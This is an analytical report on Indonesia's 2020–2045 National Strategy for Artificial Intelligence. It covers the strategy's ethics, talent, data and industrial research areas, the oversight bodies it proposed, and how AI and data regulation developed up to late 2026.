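# The four focus areas of Indonesia's National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence (Stranas KA): ethics, talent, data and industrial research

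## The 2020 strategy and its four focus areas

Stranas KA (Strategi Nasional Kecerdasan Artifisial) is Indonesia's national strategy for artificial intelligence for 2020 to 2045. The government launched it in August 2020 to support Vision Indonesia 2045, an older programme for a country that is "sovereign, advanced, just and prosperous" by 2045, the centenary of Indonesian independence. The strategy has four focus areas that apply across the whole economy: ethics and policy, talent development, infrastructure and data, and industrial research and innovation. It also names five priority sectors where the government wants to use AI first.

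BPPT's *Strategi Nasional Kecerdasan Artifisial 2020-2045* (2020) defines Stranas KA on its cover as an *arah kebijakan nasional*, a direction of national policy, that ministries, agencies, regional governments and other parties are to use as a reference for their work on AI. It is therefore guidance, not law. In Indonesia, such a plan is usually made binding by a presidential regulation (Perpres), which ranks below a statute and a government regulation. In March 2020, one was still planned for that July, according to InfoKomputer's *Strategi pemerintah kembangkan teknologi artificial intelligence* (2020), but the strategy came out without it.

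Stranas KA is advisory, but it draws on two policies that ministries are legally required to follow. One Data Indonesia, which sets common standards for government data, rests on Presidential Regulation 39 of 2019, and the national research master plan rests on Presidential Regulation 38 of 2018. Stranas KA also states that AI programmes in line with the medium-term development plan for 2020–2024 could share in that plan's state funding.

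### Drafting and launch

The initiative came from the research ministry. On 20 November 2019, Bambang Brodjonegoro, the minister of research and technology, told an economic forum in Jakarta that AI was not yet in the national roadmap and that he had asked his ministry to formulate a strategy, according to Tempo's *Govt Eyes Artificial Intelligence Strategy Completion in 2020* (2019). In a speech on 24 February 2020, he announced BPPT, the Agency for the Assessment and Application of Technology, a state body for applied research, as the strategy's coordinator, according to Medcom.id's *Govt to Create National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2020). BPPT had evidently already begun, because four days earlier one of its directors, Michael Andreas Purwoadi, had given July 2020 as the target date in Tempo's *BPPT to Complete National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2020).

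BPPT roughly kept to that date. The two forewords, by Brodjonegoro and BPPT's head, Hammam Riza, are from July 2020. The minister launched the strategy on Monday 10 August in a broadcast address for the 25th National Technology Awakening Day, as reported in ANTARA's *Ministry launches AI strategy on National Technology Day* (2020). The government released the text as an e-book, and BPPT's own press brought out the first printing in December 2020. In his foreword, Brodjonegoro promises a public consultation that will enrich the strategy, and the December printing still has this promise in the future tense.

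Eighty people wrote the text in five working groups, one for each focus area and a fifth for priority sectors and quick wins. An official of the research ministry chaired the ethics group, and a computer scientist from the University of Indonesia chaired the talent group. Purwoadi of BPPT chaired the data group, and a director-level technologist from the state bank BRI chaired the industrial research group. Members came from the communications ministry, the statistics agency, the financial regulator, the cyber security agency, the air force, the larger universities, and companies such as Bukalapak, Tokopedia, Telkom and Kata.ai.

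BPPT described this mix as a "quadruple helix", a term that recurs throughout the strategy. It means collaboration among government, universities, industry and communities, each contributing what the others lack. Government, for example, brings regulation and demand, and universities bring trained people. "Community" is the least clear of the four categories. In the working groups, the community seats went to professional and trade associations, including societies for AI, pattern recognition, computational linguistics and health technology. The member lists contain no consumer group, trade union or human rights organisation.

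Criticism from that side came only after publication. Iswara (2020), in *Care needed in new national AI strategy*, collected reactions in the week of the launch. Alia Yofira Karunian, a researcher at the rights organisation ELSAM, wanted any use of AI to rest on fairness, accountability and transparency, and wanted people to have a right not to be subject to automated decisions. Wisnu Jatmiko, a professor of AI and robotics at the University of Indonesia, saw the strategy as a statement of "good faith" but thought the country first had to repair its internet connections and train more capable people. Neither rejected the plan, but both thought it needed certain conditions in place before it could work, and the drafters had been fairly frank about that.

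### From weaknesses to focus areas

The drafters say the four areas came from a SWOT analysis, which lists a country's strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats. They took the headings from the World Economic Forum's *A Framework for Developing a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2019), a guide for governments that had no AI strategy yet. In the Forum's method, a government first assesses its strengths and weaknesses under five headings (workforce, digitisation and infrastructure, collaboration between industry and academia, training capacity, regulation), then its opportunities and threats under four more (innovation ecosystem, industry adoption, public-sector adoption, international collaboration). The result should show where the strategy needs to concentrate.

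The Indonesian list of weaknesses is long and, for an official document, blunt. Under regulation BPPT recorded that Indonesia had:

- no legal instrument on the ethics of developing and using AI;
- no body to supervise AI in society;
- no national AI standard;
- too few rules on sharing data and infrastructure for research.

On infrastructure, Stranas KA noted that few Indonesian datasets were open to researchers, citing text and speech collections in Indonesian as an example. It also said that silo attitudes (*ego-sektoral*) still hindered the execution of the existing One Data Indonesia policy, with each government agency guarding its own data. On workforce, it said that Indonesia had few AI experts, lecturers and professors, and that graduates in mathematics, science, engineering and computing were poorly prepared for AI jobs.

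Stranas KA also lists strengths that correspond to several of these weaknesses. It counts the national and regional languages as valuable material for language models, though hardly any of that material was open. It also counts a "legal umbrella" for AI ethics as a strength because the constitution and Pancasila supply the values, though no instrument existed to apply those values to AI. Pancasila is the set of five founding principles of the Indonesian state: belief in God, humanity, national unity, democracy and social justice. Laws and policies routinely cite it. The principles are broad enough to be compatible with almost any decent AI policy, which makes this a smaller strength than it appears.

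The analysis lacks numbers. Its table lists shortages of experts and open datasets but does not quantify them, and it does not rank the problems. By contrast, the Forum's guide had described how Japan based its strategy on a projected shortage of 47,810 specialists in AI, big data and connected devices in 2020. Without a starting figure like this, nobody can later measure how far a weakness has shrunk.

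The analysis may also have confirmed the four areas rather than produced them. The introduction to the strategy sorts Indonesia's challenges into the same four groups some pages before the SWOT table: skilled workers, rules for responsible use, computing and data, and the readiness of industry and the public sector to adopt AI. The working groups were divided the same way. The division also resembles the Forum's own list of what any national strategy should contain, which begins with data protection and ethics, research that joins industry and academia, and preparation of the workforce. This suggests that the four areas came as much from an international template as from a diagnosis of Indonesia, though that does not make them a bad choice.

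Between its SWOT table and its focus areas, Stranas KA lists 43 short strategies, each meant to use a strength or opportunity or to counter a weakness or threat. Ethics and policy has 19 of them, infrastructure and data 12, industrial research 7 and talent 5. The count of 19 overstates the emphasis on ethics because it includes industrial policy measures such as incentives for start-ups, preference for domestic products in government procurement, better pay for AI specialists and measures to make consumers buy Indonesian products. These fall under ethics and policy because it is the only area with "policy" in its name.

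### The missions and the framework

Each area has a mission. For ethics and policy, it is to create AI that is ethical in accordance with the values of Pancasila. For talent development, it is to prepare AI talent that is competitive and of good character. For infrastructure and data, it is to build a data and infrastructure ecosystem in which AI contributes to the interests of the state. For industrial research and innovation, it is to grow a collaborative ecosystem that speeds up reform of the bureaucracy and national industry.

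Stranas KA uses "interests of the state" to mean sovereignty over data and infrastructure, so the data mission concerns control of data as well as its supply. "Good character" refers to discipline, creativity, persistence and a national outlook, which the strategy connects with President Joko Widodo's "mental revolution" campaign.

A diagram shows the four areas and their missions supporting five priority sectors, and the whole framework contributing to Vision Indonesia 2045. The sectors are health services, bureaucratic reform, education and research, food security, and mobility and smart cities. The logic is that a hospital or farming project needs all four areas at once: rules, people, data and a developed product. Some accounts instead list the five as AI, the internet of things, robotics, augmented reality and 3D printing. As Iswara made clear, those were the technologies the research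 ministry as a whole was working on, and they are not part of the strategy's framework.

Stranas KA cites a study for the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation, which found that the AI strategies of six leading countries had vague targets, and it promises that Indonesia's will be measurable. Only the industrial research mission comes close to meeting that promise. It aims for AI to raise gross domestic product by 10.5 percent in 2030 and 22.5 percent in 2045, and for Indonesia to be among the world's top ten in mastery of AI by 2030. The indicator for data and infrastructure is the "number and quality" of the actors and objects in its goals, with no figure given. The missions for ethics and talent have goals but no indicator.

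### New institutions in charge

Within thirteen months of the launch, both the ministry that commissioned Stranas KA and the agency that coordinated it no longer existed. The government dissolved the research ministry on 28 April 2021 and transferred its research work to BRIN, the National Research and Innovation Agency, as ISEAS's *The National Research and Innovation Agency (BRIN)* (2021) records. BRIN had previously been attached to the ministry, and Brodjonegoro had headed both. It now reported directly to the president. Its new head, Laksana Tri Handoko, had been a senior member of the Stranas KA drafting team.

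The Government of Indonesia's *Peraturan Presiden Republik Indonesia Nomor 78 Tahun 2021* (2021), dated 24 August 2021, transferred BPPT's tasks, functions and powers to BRIN and allowed a year for the move. It replaced a regulation from earlier in 2021 that had already ordered the merger. The integration took place on 1 September, according to The Indonesia's *BRIN consolidates 919 research units in 74 ministries, agencies* (2022).

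This change affected the strategy directly, because its roadmap names BPPT as the executing agency for many programmes, in fields including energy, supply chains, finance and defence, with a schedule that runs to 2045. BRIN inherited these duties along with those of three other research bodies, and no regulation required it to give the AI programmes any priority. The New Zealand Embassy in Jakarta's *Indonesia's National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that BRIN still referred to the strategy in its planning. But it had become hard to tell who was responsible for the strategy. The OECD's *National AI Strategy* (2025), an entry in the organisation's register of AI policies, records 186 programmes in the strategy and lists it as active. The entry, which the OECD updated in December 2025, names the Ministry of Research and Technology as an implementing body, more than four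 years after the ministry was dissolved.

The communications ministry, called Kominfo until 2024 and now Komdigi (the Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs), has taken over the lead on AI policy. In 2020 it was one of many participants, with one official in the ethics group and another in the data group. In August 2025 it released a white paper on a national AI roadmap for public comment, along with draft ethics guidelines. A 443-member task force wrote the white paper, which GovInsider's *Indonesia unveils national AI roadmap* describes as building on the 2020 strategy.

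The four areas are still recognisable in the roadmap. The OECD's entry on it lists seven elements. Ethics and policy are now separate, while talent, infrastructure and data, and industrial research continue much as before. The two additions are investment and financing, and a set of priority uses. The roadmap and the ethics guidelines have been slow to gain legal force. Both were still waiting for final sign-off in May 2026, according to The Jakarta Post's *Energizing Indonesia's rise as an AI contender* (2026).

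## Ethics and policy: principles, proposed oversight bodies and later AI rules

The ethics chapter of Stranas KA covers the values that AI in Indonesia should follow and the laws and bodies that would enforce them. Many of the values have reappeared in later Indonesian rules on AI, but the proposed oversight bodies appear never to have been set up. In October 2026 the government was still preparing the presidential regulations meant to make AI policy binding.

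### The five groups of values

BPPT sorts the values into five groups: human benefit, Pancasila, reliable and accountable systems, cooperation among stakeholders, and the ten principles of the Science and Technology Law (Law No. 11 of 2019). The groups overlap, and transparency appears in three of them. Cooperation is also more a way of working than a value. According to Stranas KA, the quadruple helix would make policies practical and help both research and business grow.

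The human benefit group has the most detail. It starts from the idea that AI should serve people, and that the public will trust it if it does. For AI to deserve that trust, the drafters set six requirements:

- human oversight of the system;
- technical robustness and security, including a backup plan for failures;
- privacy and data governance, with rules on access to data and protection of its quality;
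- transparency, so that people can understand and trace the system's decisions;
- social and environmental well-being, in line with sustainable development;
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness.

Human oversight can take three forms. With a "human in the loop", a person can intervene in every decision the system makes. With a "human on the loop", people can intervene during the system's design and then monitor it in operation. A "human in command" oversees everything the system does, including its wider economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and decides when and how to use it. If a bank used AI to assess loans, the first form would let an officer overrule any decision. Under the second, staff would design the model and watch its results. Under the third, managers could decide not to use it for certain customers. The forms differ greatly in cost and strictness, but the strategy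 gives no guidance on which form suits which use.

The six requirements closely follow the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an expert group appointed by the European Commission. The definitions of the three forms of oversight are nearly a translation. Stranas KA omits the European caveat that human intervention in every decision is often neither possible nor desirable. It also omits the seventh European requirement, accountability, which includes audits, reporting of harm and redress for the people affected.

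The third group of values includes accountability, but mostly in the limited sense of openness, meaning that developers should tell the government and the public how they develop a system so that someone can answer for it. The chapter has no procedure for people harmed by an AI system to complain or get compensation. This gap is surprising because the G20, of which Indonesia is a member, had adopted accountability as one of its five AI principles in Osaka in June 2019, and the introduction to Stranas KA lists all five and promises to take them into account.

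The fairness requirement is narrower than its title suggests. It focuses on inclusion and access, so that everyone can use AI products and services. But a system open to everyone can still treat some groups worse than others, for example by rejecting more of their loan applications. The European guidelines address this kind of bias directly.

The rest of the third group covers both ethics and product quality. A safe system is one that developers can test and that does not threaten people's safety or human rights. A reliable system is always available or comes with a minimum service-level agreement, a contract in which the supplier promises a certain standard of service.

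The Pancasila group is harder to apply. The drafters read the five principles together through a "family" outlook (*kekeluargaan*), which puts the interests of the many first while respecting the dignity of each individual. With AI, these two aims can conflict. Suppose a face recognition system helps the police find suspects but often misidentifies people from one region. Whether someone accepts those errors might depend on whether they put the many or individual dignity first. The chapter has no rule for such a case, so Pancasila gives developers a general outlook but no test that their system could fail.

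The ten principles in the last group come from a law on science and technology in general. They are:

1. faith in and devotion to God;
2. humanity;
3. justice;
4. public benefit;
5. security and safety;
6. scientific truth;
7. transparency;
8. accessibility;
9. respect for traditional knowledge and local wisdom;
10. state sovereignty.

The first and the last two have no counterpart in the European list, and they could have led to rules specific to Indonesia. For example, respect for traditional knowledge might require a company to get a community's consent before training a model on that community's oral literature. The strategy lists the principles without working out any such consequences.

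### Liability and the programme of new laws

Stranas KA argues that AI cannot be a legal subject, meaning a holder of rights and duties, because it is a technological product of humans. Most lawyers would accept the conclusion, but the reason is weak. Companies are human creations too, and the same passage counts "bodies formed by humans" among legal subjects. A better reason is that an AI system has no money to pay damages, and making it liable could let the company behind it escape liability. If AI cannot be liable, a person or an organisation must be, but the chapter does not say whether that should be the developer, the company that deploys the system or the person who uses it.

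On regulation, Stranas KA treats AI as one technology among others. The general law on science and technology applies first, and each sector then adds its own rules. The strategy distinguishes four kinds of rule: rules for particular techniques, such as automated decisions and face recognition; rules for uses in fields such as finance, health and personnel management; liability for unintended harm; and codes of ethics that incorporate proposals from business associations. It names eleven state institutions with overlapping powers over AI, from the research ministry to the cyber security agency, so coordination is a large part of the problem.

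The chapter then sets out eight programmes. The first is to apply an existing 2016 ministerial regulation on information security. The drafters considered such rules broad enough but poorly implemented. They also wanted BPPT to audit AI technology until a specialised body could take over, and parliament to pass bills on personal data and cyber security. Parliament passed the personal data bill in 2022. The cyber security bill was still in progress in November 2026, according to Putra (2026) in *Komisi I DPR Usulkan RUU Kecerdasan Artifisial Masuk Prolegnas 2027*. BPPT has since merged into BRIN, which left the audit plan without its assigned agency.

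Another programme was to turn Stranas KA into a presidential regulation. The drafters argued that this would legally bind every stakeholder to the strategy's targets. They assigned the research ministry to start the draft and classed the programme as medium-term, because such a regulation can take more than a year to write. Much depended on the regulation, which could, for example, have ordered the creation of an organisation outside government to support AI development and advise on policy.

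### Four bodies to oversee AI

Different parts of Stranas KA propose four bodies to oversee AI or its data, with little explanation of how they would fit together.

| Body | Place in the strategy | Intended task | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Ethics Council | List of short strategies after the SWOT table | Make rules on data sharing and supervise the use of shared data | Not described |
| National Data and AI Ethics Council | Same list | Supervise the responsible use of AI in society | Not described |
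| Ethics Commission | Ethics chapter | Direct national AI policy and enforce codes of ethics | Ad hoc, with members from several disciplines |
| AI Council | Data chapter | Arbitrate between data producers and data users | Independent experts from industry, the public sector and universities |

The two ethics councils may be the same idea under two names, though they were proposed in response to different entries in the SWOT analysis. Neither appears among the ethics chapter's eight programmes, where the Ethics Commission (*Komisi Etik*) has the supervisory role instead.

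The Commission has its legal basis in Article 39 of the Science and Technology Law. According to BPPT, it has three functions: reviewing whether proposed work is ethically acceptable; evaluating and supervising compliance with the codes of ethics for research, development, assessment and application in each field; and investigating breaches of those codes and imposing sanctions. Stranas KA adds a much larger role for the Commission as the body responsible for AI, in which it would direct national policy and keep development in line with the strategy and the national interest.

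There is some case for using the Commission to supervise commercial AI. Its remit includes the "application" of technology, so it can extend beyond research. It can impose sanctions, and it already had a basis in statute, so the government did not have to wait for a new law. Under one of the ethics mission's goals, the Commission would also work with universities and industry.

But the Commission's functions are those of a research ethics committee, which usually judges a project before it begins, and they fit commercial products badly. A lender may retrain its credit model many times after launch, and each version may treat borrowers differently, so the model needs repeated checks, which are difficult for an ad hoc body. The Commission would also need power to demand data from a company and to order it to withdraw a system, and neither is among its three functions. Its sanctions depend on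 a code of ethics, and in 2020 BPPT still had to write the one for AI. BPPT was also due to run many of the strategy's AI programmes, so it would have written the rules for its own work. A sector regulator with permanent staff and control over licences, such as the financial regulator, seems better placed to supervise a lender's model.

The programme heading for the AI Council (*Dewan Kecerdasan Artifisial*) describes it as a data governance council that arbitrates between data producers and users, but none of its five listed tasks involves settling disputes. The tasks are to hold open dialogue among the sectors, share research expertise, look out for new technologies, advise the government and an "Office for AI", and shape public perception of AI. An arbitrator would also need a procedure for hearing both sides and a way to enforce its decisions, and the strategy provides neither. Promoting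 AI to the public could also make it hard for the council to appear neutral.

The mismatch probably arose because the drafters borrowed the description of a British advisory committee and put it under a heading that called for an arbitrator. At the time, the United Kingdom had an AI Council, an independent committee of experts that advised ministers, as well as a government Office for AI and an industrial policy programme called the AI and Data Grand Challenge. The Indonesian list ends with raising the profile of AI and the "big challenge of data", which reads like a translation of the programme's name.

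The government appears never to have created any of the four bodies for AI. The closest equivalent to come out of the strategy is KORIKA, the collaboration body for research and industry. GovInsider describes it as an organisation of scientists, technocrats and industry leaders that works to speed up the growth of AI in Indonesia, which is a promotional role rather than a supervisory one.

### The 2023 circular and guidance for finance

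In December 2023, more than three years after Stranas KA, the communications ministry issued the first national document devoted to AI ethics, Circular Letter No. 9 of 2023. It is addressed to businesses that do AI-based programming and to public and private operators of electronic systems, a category that covers most online services. The circular lists nine values: inclusivity, humanity, security, accessibility, transparency, credibility and accountability, personal data protection, sustainable development and the environment, and intellectual property.

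Most of these have a counterpart in the 2020 strategy, but the circular makes accountability one of the main values and adds intellectual property. The two documents differ more in form. The circular is short and addressed directly to companies, while Stranas KA mainly assigns work to ministries.

As a circular letter, it is outside Indonesia's formal hierarchy of legislation, and a company that ignores it risks a penalty only if it also breaks another rule. ANTARA News calls the circular "soft regulation" and reports that the technology industry welcomed it, having long asked for clearer guidelines. According to the same report, the government planned to follow it with stricter, legally binding rules in line with Stranas KA.

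The Financial Services Authority (OJK), which had an official in the strategy's ethics working group, published a guide to a code of ethics for AI in financial technology in late 2023, together with the industry's associations. Pancasila comes first among its principles, which also include benefit, fairness and accountability, transparency, and robustness. In April 2025 OJK added guidance on AI governance for banks. Both documents resemble the 2020 values and fit the drafters' idea that each sector should add its own rules. They are also guidance, but firms have more reason to follow them because OJK licenses and inspects those firms.

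### From the white paper to the draft regulations

The August 2025 white paper has the most direct link to Stranas KA. It puts the 2020 strategy into operation and sets priorities for 2025 to 2029, according to the OECD's entry, *White paper on the National Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2026). MLex's *Indonesia publishes AI roadmap, ethics framework ahead of centennial goals* reports that it is nearly 200 pages long. Its task force included civil society and the media, according to GovInsider, so it was broader than the 2020 working groups.

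A second OECD entry, *Public Consultation of the White Paper on the National Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2026), states that the consultation is meant to enrich the material, which is similar to what the research minister promised for Stranas KA in 2020.

Two presidential regulations were to follow, one on the road map and one on AI ethics. Some reports describe them as a single regulation, but the lawyers Fitrianggraeni and Putri cite a separate 2025 draft on ethics in one article and a draft on the road map for 2026–2029 in another.

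Both drafts mainly give duties to the state. The road map would have ministries and regional governments adopt AI between 2026 and 2029, according to Digital Watch's *Indonesia plans AI integration across major government programmes*. They would use it in the free meals programme, among others, a flagship policy of President Prabowo Subianto worth about $15 billion. Stranas KA also called for AI in public administration, but it predates the meals programme by several years, so the draft adapts the older strategy to a new president's priorities.

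The ethics draft stays closer to the language of the 2020 strategy. According to Fitrianggraeni and Putri, its preamble refers to human rights, social justice and human dignity. They say ministries and agencies would have to keep reviewing their policies and build the values of social justice and national unity "into AI algorithms", so that the technology does not widen economic or gender gaps. Both values come from Pancasila. The draft goes further than Stranas KA because it includes a measurable harm. A ministry could check, for example, whether a system rejects more women than men for a benefit. It is much less clear how anyone would build national unity into an algorithm or check for it.

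The government has repeatedly missed its target dates for these rules. In July 2023, officials expected a presidential regulation on AI as early as the end of that year, with implementing rules in effect by the end of 2025, according to *Creative and ICT*, a report from New Zealand's foreign ministry (MFAT). BRIN's new research centre for AI and cyber security was to help draft the rules. In January 2026, the target was early 2026, according to RRI's *Indonesia Moves Toward National AI Regulation* (2026). A research brief by Indonesia's parliament (DPR RI, 2026) described the rules as a government priority for the year.

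On 27 July 2026 the communications ministry announced that drafting was complete (Digital Policy Alert, *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs announced completion of drafting*, 2026). The next day the deputy minister, Nezar Patria, said that the ministries had finished their joint review and that only the president's approval was missing (MLex, *Indonesia to pursue AI law after presidential regulation lays groundwork*, 2026). On 20 October, Wicaksono's *Indonesia Siapkan Aturan Etika AI dan Peta Jalan Nasional* (2026) still described both sets of rules as in preparation. Neither had a number or date of signature by then, and the road map's first year was nearly over.

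In November, the ministry was also working with the cyber security agency on rules about attacks by AI agents, according to CNN Indonesia's *Antisipasi Serangan Agen AI, Komdigi Siapkan Regulasi* (2026). The 2020 ethics chapter had treated security mainly as protecting information systems and the AI within them.

### Decree or statute

On 17 November 2026, Commission I, the parliamentary committee that deals with communications, asked for an AI bill to go on the 2027 legislative programme. Its deputy chair, Dave Laksono, argued that Indonesia still had no such law and was falling behind Malaysia and Singapore, as Putra reports.

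The legal argument for a statute is stronger than the comparison with neighbours. Under Law No. 12 of 2011 on lawmaking, which Stranas KA cites, only statutes and regional regulations may contain criminal penalties. A presidential regulation can give ministries orders, but it is a weak basis for punishing a company. A later president can also replace it without parliament's approval.

Many people worry that binding rules would drive large technology companies away. An article in the collection of Perpustakaan DPR, the parliamentary library, responds that such companies have stayed in Europe despite paying very large fines there. The comparison is only partly convincing, because the European market is much richer and harder to give up. But Indonesia has the largest digital economy in Southeast Asia, and few companies would readily leave it.

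According to Nezar, the government plans to set up a governance framework by presidential regulation first and follow it with a dedicated AI law. Starting with a regulation is practical because much of the work is coordinating ministries, which a president can order directly. Edwin Hidayat Abdullah, a director general at the communications ministry, has described the road map as a way to align rules across sectors, according to DPR RI. Batam News Asia's *Indonesia Prepares AI Presidential Regulation to Balance Innovation and Accountability* (2026) reports that the ministry wants the rules to support growth as well as set ethical standards. A regulation is also easier to revise than a statute if that balance turns out wrong.

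A decree could settle which ministry is responsible for what, and this is a better argument for starting with one than the usual argument, speed. Parliament has been slow, as the cyber security bill shows, but a presidential regulation on AI has also been under discussion since 2020, even though it has needed only the government's agreement. A statute would still have to provide the penalties and an overseer with power over companies.

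Parliament is not close to passing that statute. Commission I was still working on the cyber security and broadcasting bills and left the legislation committee to judge how urgent an AI law was. The committee's chair, Bob Hasan, was willing to put the bill on the short-term list if an academic draft, the study that sets out the case for a new law, was ready. Otherwise, he told Commission I, it would have to go on the medium-term list.

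## Data and infrastructure: sharing, state access and computing

Indonesia has gone further in making binding law on data than on any other focus area. Parliament passed the Personal Data Protection Law in 2022 and a One Data Indonesia Law in October 2026, though the agency that should enforce the data protection law does not exist yet. The government's 2025 computing plans repeat much of what BPPT proposed in 2020.

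### Duplicate records and scarce training data

The data chapter of Stranas KA traces the country's data problems to 2003, when a presidential instruction started the move to electronic government. Each agency digitised its paperwork in its own format, and agencies ended up with conflicting records on subjects such as poor families and farm production. Banks, telecoms companies and health businesses did much the same with their customer records. If two ministries disagree about which families are poor, a model that allocates aid will repeat the errors in whichever list it is trained on.

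Indonesia also lacked local training data, meaning examples that people have labelled with the right answer. BPPT's rule of thumb is a thousand labelled examples for each class that a model has to recognise. In speech recognition it treats every word as a class, so a vocabulary of 5,000 words would need five million recordings, from speakers with different accents. Foreign data are a poor substitute because accents, card fraud and credit habits differ from country to country. The thousand-example rule is rough, since some classes are harder to tell apart than others, and developers now often need fewer new examples because they adapt a model that has already learned from general data. Still, people did much of the labelling by hand, so the rule explains why the drafters worried about cost.

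The chapter's figures for data centres are inconsistent. One passage gives a total of more than 2,700 across the government. Another cites a 2018 survey by the communications ministry that found more than 700 in 630 central and regional agencies, an average of four per agency. The 700 is probably a misprint for 2,700, since 2,700 centres would average about 4.3 per agency and 700 only 1.1. Many of these centres are probably little more than server rooms.

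### From an agency's database to a developer

BPPT did not propose to gather all this data in one place. It wanted a connecting system between data producers and data users, an idea it took from a 2018 presidential regulation on electronic government. The system would work like this:

1. Each agency or company keeps its own database.
2. It adds an application programming interface (API), through which other programs can request data, and metadata, which describe what the data contain.
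3. A data broker connects the databases to a "data lake", a large cloud store for data in many formats, and publishes a searchable catalogue of the metadata.
4. A user finds a dataset in the catalogue, logs in under the rules of the agency that holds it, pays any fee and receives the data.
5. The user can put cleaned or processed data back into the lake.

For example, a start-up that wants to build software to spot tuberculosis in chest X-rays would need, by the rule of thumb, a thousand images of infected lungs and a thousand of healthy ones. Without a shared system, it has to approach hospitals one by one. Under BPPT's design, each hospital would remove names and identity numbers before adding images to the shared store, and would describe its collection in the catalogue. The start-up could then find suitable images in one search, apply for access and train its model without learning who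 the patients are.

One hospital may label images based on a radiologist's opinion and another based on laboratory tests. A catalogue with good metadata would reveal that difference but not remove it. A hospital might also refuse access to its data, and the proposed AI Council would have had no power to overrule it.

The broker would be a new kind of business, which the industry ministry would promote. A company that earns money from data has a reason to make the data easy to use, and a broker could save agencies the cost of rebuilding their systems to a common standard. But its fees could be too high for university researchers. The lake would store data as well as metadata, so the promise that data stay with each agency is only partly true. A breach at the broker could expose copies from many agencies at once.

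### One Data Indonesia becomes a law

For government data, Stranas KA relies on the existing One Data Indonesia policy. Its own programme to strengthen that policy consists of one paragraph on why data quality matters. The more substantial change came in 2026, when the policy became a statute. The House of Representatives adopted the bill as its own initiative on 21 July, according to CNN Indonesia's *Ketok Palu, RUU Satu Data Indonesia Resmi Jadi Usul Inisiatif DPR* (2026). It passed the bill on 6 October.

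Anugrahadi (2026), in *DPR Sahkan RUU Satu Data Indonesia Jadi Undang-Undang*, reports that the law has 141 articles and puts what it calls National Basic Data under state control. These data will be the main reference for development planning, budgets and social assistance. The law divides them into six clusters and classes each dataset as open, limited or closed. Sturman Panjaitan, who chaired the working committee on the bill, told the House that the data do not all have to go to one place. Ministries, regions and villages will continue to produce and manage their own data, but with the same standards, metadata, reference codes and master data.

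This is close to BPPT's design, except that a public body answering to the president will coordinate the system, whereas BPPT had also wanted commercial brokers. How the law affects the X-ray start-up depends largely on which class hospital data fall into. The law is also stricter than BPPT's design on foreign access, because anyone who wants to access closed data from outside Indonesia's jurisdiction, or transfer them there, needs the approval of the House. That is a strong safeguard for sensitive records, but parliament is poorly suited to judging technical requests, and a research project could wait a long time for approval.

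Khalisha (2026) reports in *Government targets two-month deadline for integrated data rules* that the government gave itself two months to write the implementing regulations. Rahayu (2026) argues in *Indonesia has a new data law. Now comes the hard part* that the main difficulty is getting such varied institutions to apply national standards in their daily work. Indonesia has around 75,000 villages, and a village office with one computer will need help to produce metadata that a ministry can use.

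### Company data and the state's strategic interests

The first goal of BPPT's data mission is for the state to be able to access all the data it needs for its strategic interests, including data that companies hold. Stranas KA states that more than 171 million Indonesians used the internet in 2018, yet the state could not obtain the data they produced, partly because parties in other countries refused access. The document was written in the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, which it cites as the clearest example of this problem.

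Under the plan, the communications ministry would designate a supervisory body for each sector, based on Government Regulation 71 of 2019. Each body would specify which company data the state needs, and companies would supply that data under "business-to-government" licences. Because data is also a commercial asset, the body would have to balance the state's needs against companies' interest in confidentiality.

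That balance leaves out the people whom the data describe. Suppose a transport regulator asks a ride-hailing company for trip records to plan bus routes. The number of trips per district and hour would be enough, but the plan does not require the regulator to request this less intrusive version. It also does not limit how long the state may keep the data or what else it may use them for, and it does not define "strategic interest".

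Ride-hailing data can be sensitive. Asia Society, a US non-profit, reported in a 2022 profile of Indonesian AI policy that drivers for the ride-hailing company Gojek had gone on strike from time to time since 2016, and that the company developed more precise tracking of drivers' locations to stop them from evading its system. An agency with those location records could work out which drivers had been at a protest.

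A separate set of proposed duties would have made public what data companies hold. Regulation 71 obliges operators of electronic systems to register with the ministry, but few agencies or companies had done so. The registration rules treated compatibility with other systems as optional. BPPT wanted companies to register a description of their interface and the metadata of the data they exchange, with sanctions for those that did not comply. To keep costs down, companies would not need a standard interface at first. The duty is fairly light, because a company can describe its interface without letting anyone use it. The drafters hoped that companies would then open their data to others, but did not require it.

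In November 2020 the communications ministry took a more direct approach with Ministerial Regulation 5, which requires private operators to register and to give the authorities access to systems and data for supervision and law enforcement. In July 2022 the ministry temporarily blocked services that had not registered, including PayPal and the games platform Steam. Digital rights groups objected that the access rules lacked independent oversight. BPPT's plan also lacks it, and this is the plan's main weakness.

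### Personal data and automated decisions

The strategy's main safeguard for privacy is anonymous or synthetic data, the latter being artificial records that imitate the patterns in real ones. BPPT argues, reasonably, that training a model requires the profiles and habits of many people but not their names. It also accepts that the state sometimes needs names, for example to pay social assistance to the right head of household. The safeguard therefore protects people during model training but not when the state wants to identify them, which is when access to "all" data is most dangerous.

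People can sometimes be identified even from anonymised training data. If a hospital in a small district removes the name from the record of a 101-year-old patient, neighbours may still recognise her. BPPT asks for strong cyber security because training uses individual records, even if anonymised, so it seems to have understood this risk. Synthetic data reduce the risk, but they can reproduce errors in the original data or miss rare diseases.

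Early commentary on the strategy often focused on problems other than privacy. *Priorities and Challenges of Indonesia's Artificial Intelligence National Strategy (Stranas KA)*, an essay by Unggul Sagena on the website of the digital rights group SAFEnet, discusses the fibre-optic network, digital skills and coordination, but not privacy. Asia Society did raise privacy when discussing the global health data platform that Indonesia proposed during its G20 presidency. It argued that such a platform could speed up research but would need tighter data protection laws.

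In 2020 the drafters could cite only a ministerial regulation on personal data. The Personal Data Protection Law (Law No. 27 of 2022) is much stronger. Article 10 gives people the right to object to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if it has legal consequences or a significant effect on them. Organisations must also assess the impact of such processing. The right to object is weaker than the full exemption Karunian of ELSAM had called for, because the decision can take effect first and the person must then notice it and object.

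Article 15 of the data protection law suspends several rights, including the right to object to automated decisions, for national security, law enforcement and the public interest in running the state, but only when the state is carrying out a statute. The One Data Indonesia Law may now count as such a statute. If so, a family that an algorithm drops from a list of aid recipients might have no right to object under the data protection law.

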